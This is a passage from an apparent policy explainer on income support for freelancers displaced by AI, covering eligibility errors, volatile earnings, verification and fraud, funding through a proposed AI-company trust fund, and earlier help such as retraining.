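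In the example of 1,000 workers, suppose 90 of the 100 who lose work can document the loss, and another 50 people qualify because of a temporary drop in income. The programme would help 90 of the 100 instead of 35, but it would make 140 payments instead of 35. The extra 50 payments are a mistake if the programme is meant only for people who have lost work, but not if it is meant to protect anyone from a sudden fall in income.

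The rule also has to separate a real loss from the normal ups and downs of freelance work. Suppose it pays when income falls at least 30% below a usual $3,000 a month. A freelancer who regularly earns $4,500, $3,000 and $1,500 in turn would qualify every third month without losing any work. Averaging over three months solves that, but it delays help. If another freelancer's income drops permanently from $3,000 to $1,500, a three-month average would reach the threshold after two months and a six-month average after four.

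Many of the people missing from exposure data would also struggle to prove they had lost income. Someone who never reported their earnings to the tax authority has no official record of them and may be afraid to create one. During the pandemic, the US Congress temporarily extended unemployment benefits to the self-employed. The programme reached many people whom the ordinary system excludes, but states had trouble verifying past earnings, and fraud was extensive.

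Cost is the other main objection. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) proposes a federal trust fund for workers and jobseekers, financed by the companies that benefit most from AI. Supporters say it would pay for training and a stronger safety net. Such a fund could pay for income support without a new tax on freelancers, but Congress would still have to decide whether freelancers could claim from it.

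Income support also arrives only after people have started losing work. A set builder who learns a year in advance that work is declining can retrain while still earning, but a payment after the last job comes too late for that. Helping people earlier requires some kind of forecast, though errors in it do less harm if the help is cheap and open to anyone who asks, such as career advice or a short course. Governments could then reserve larger payments for people whose income has fallen.
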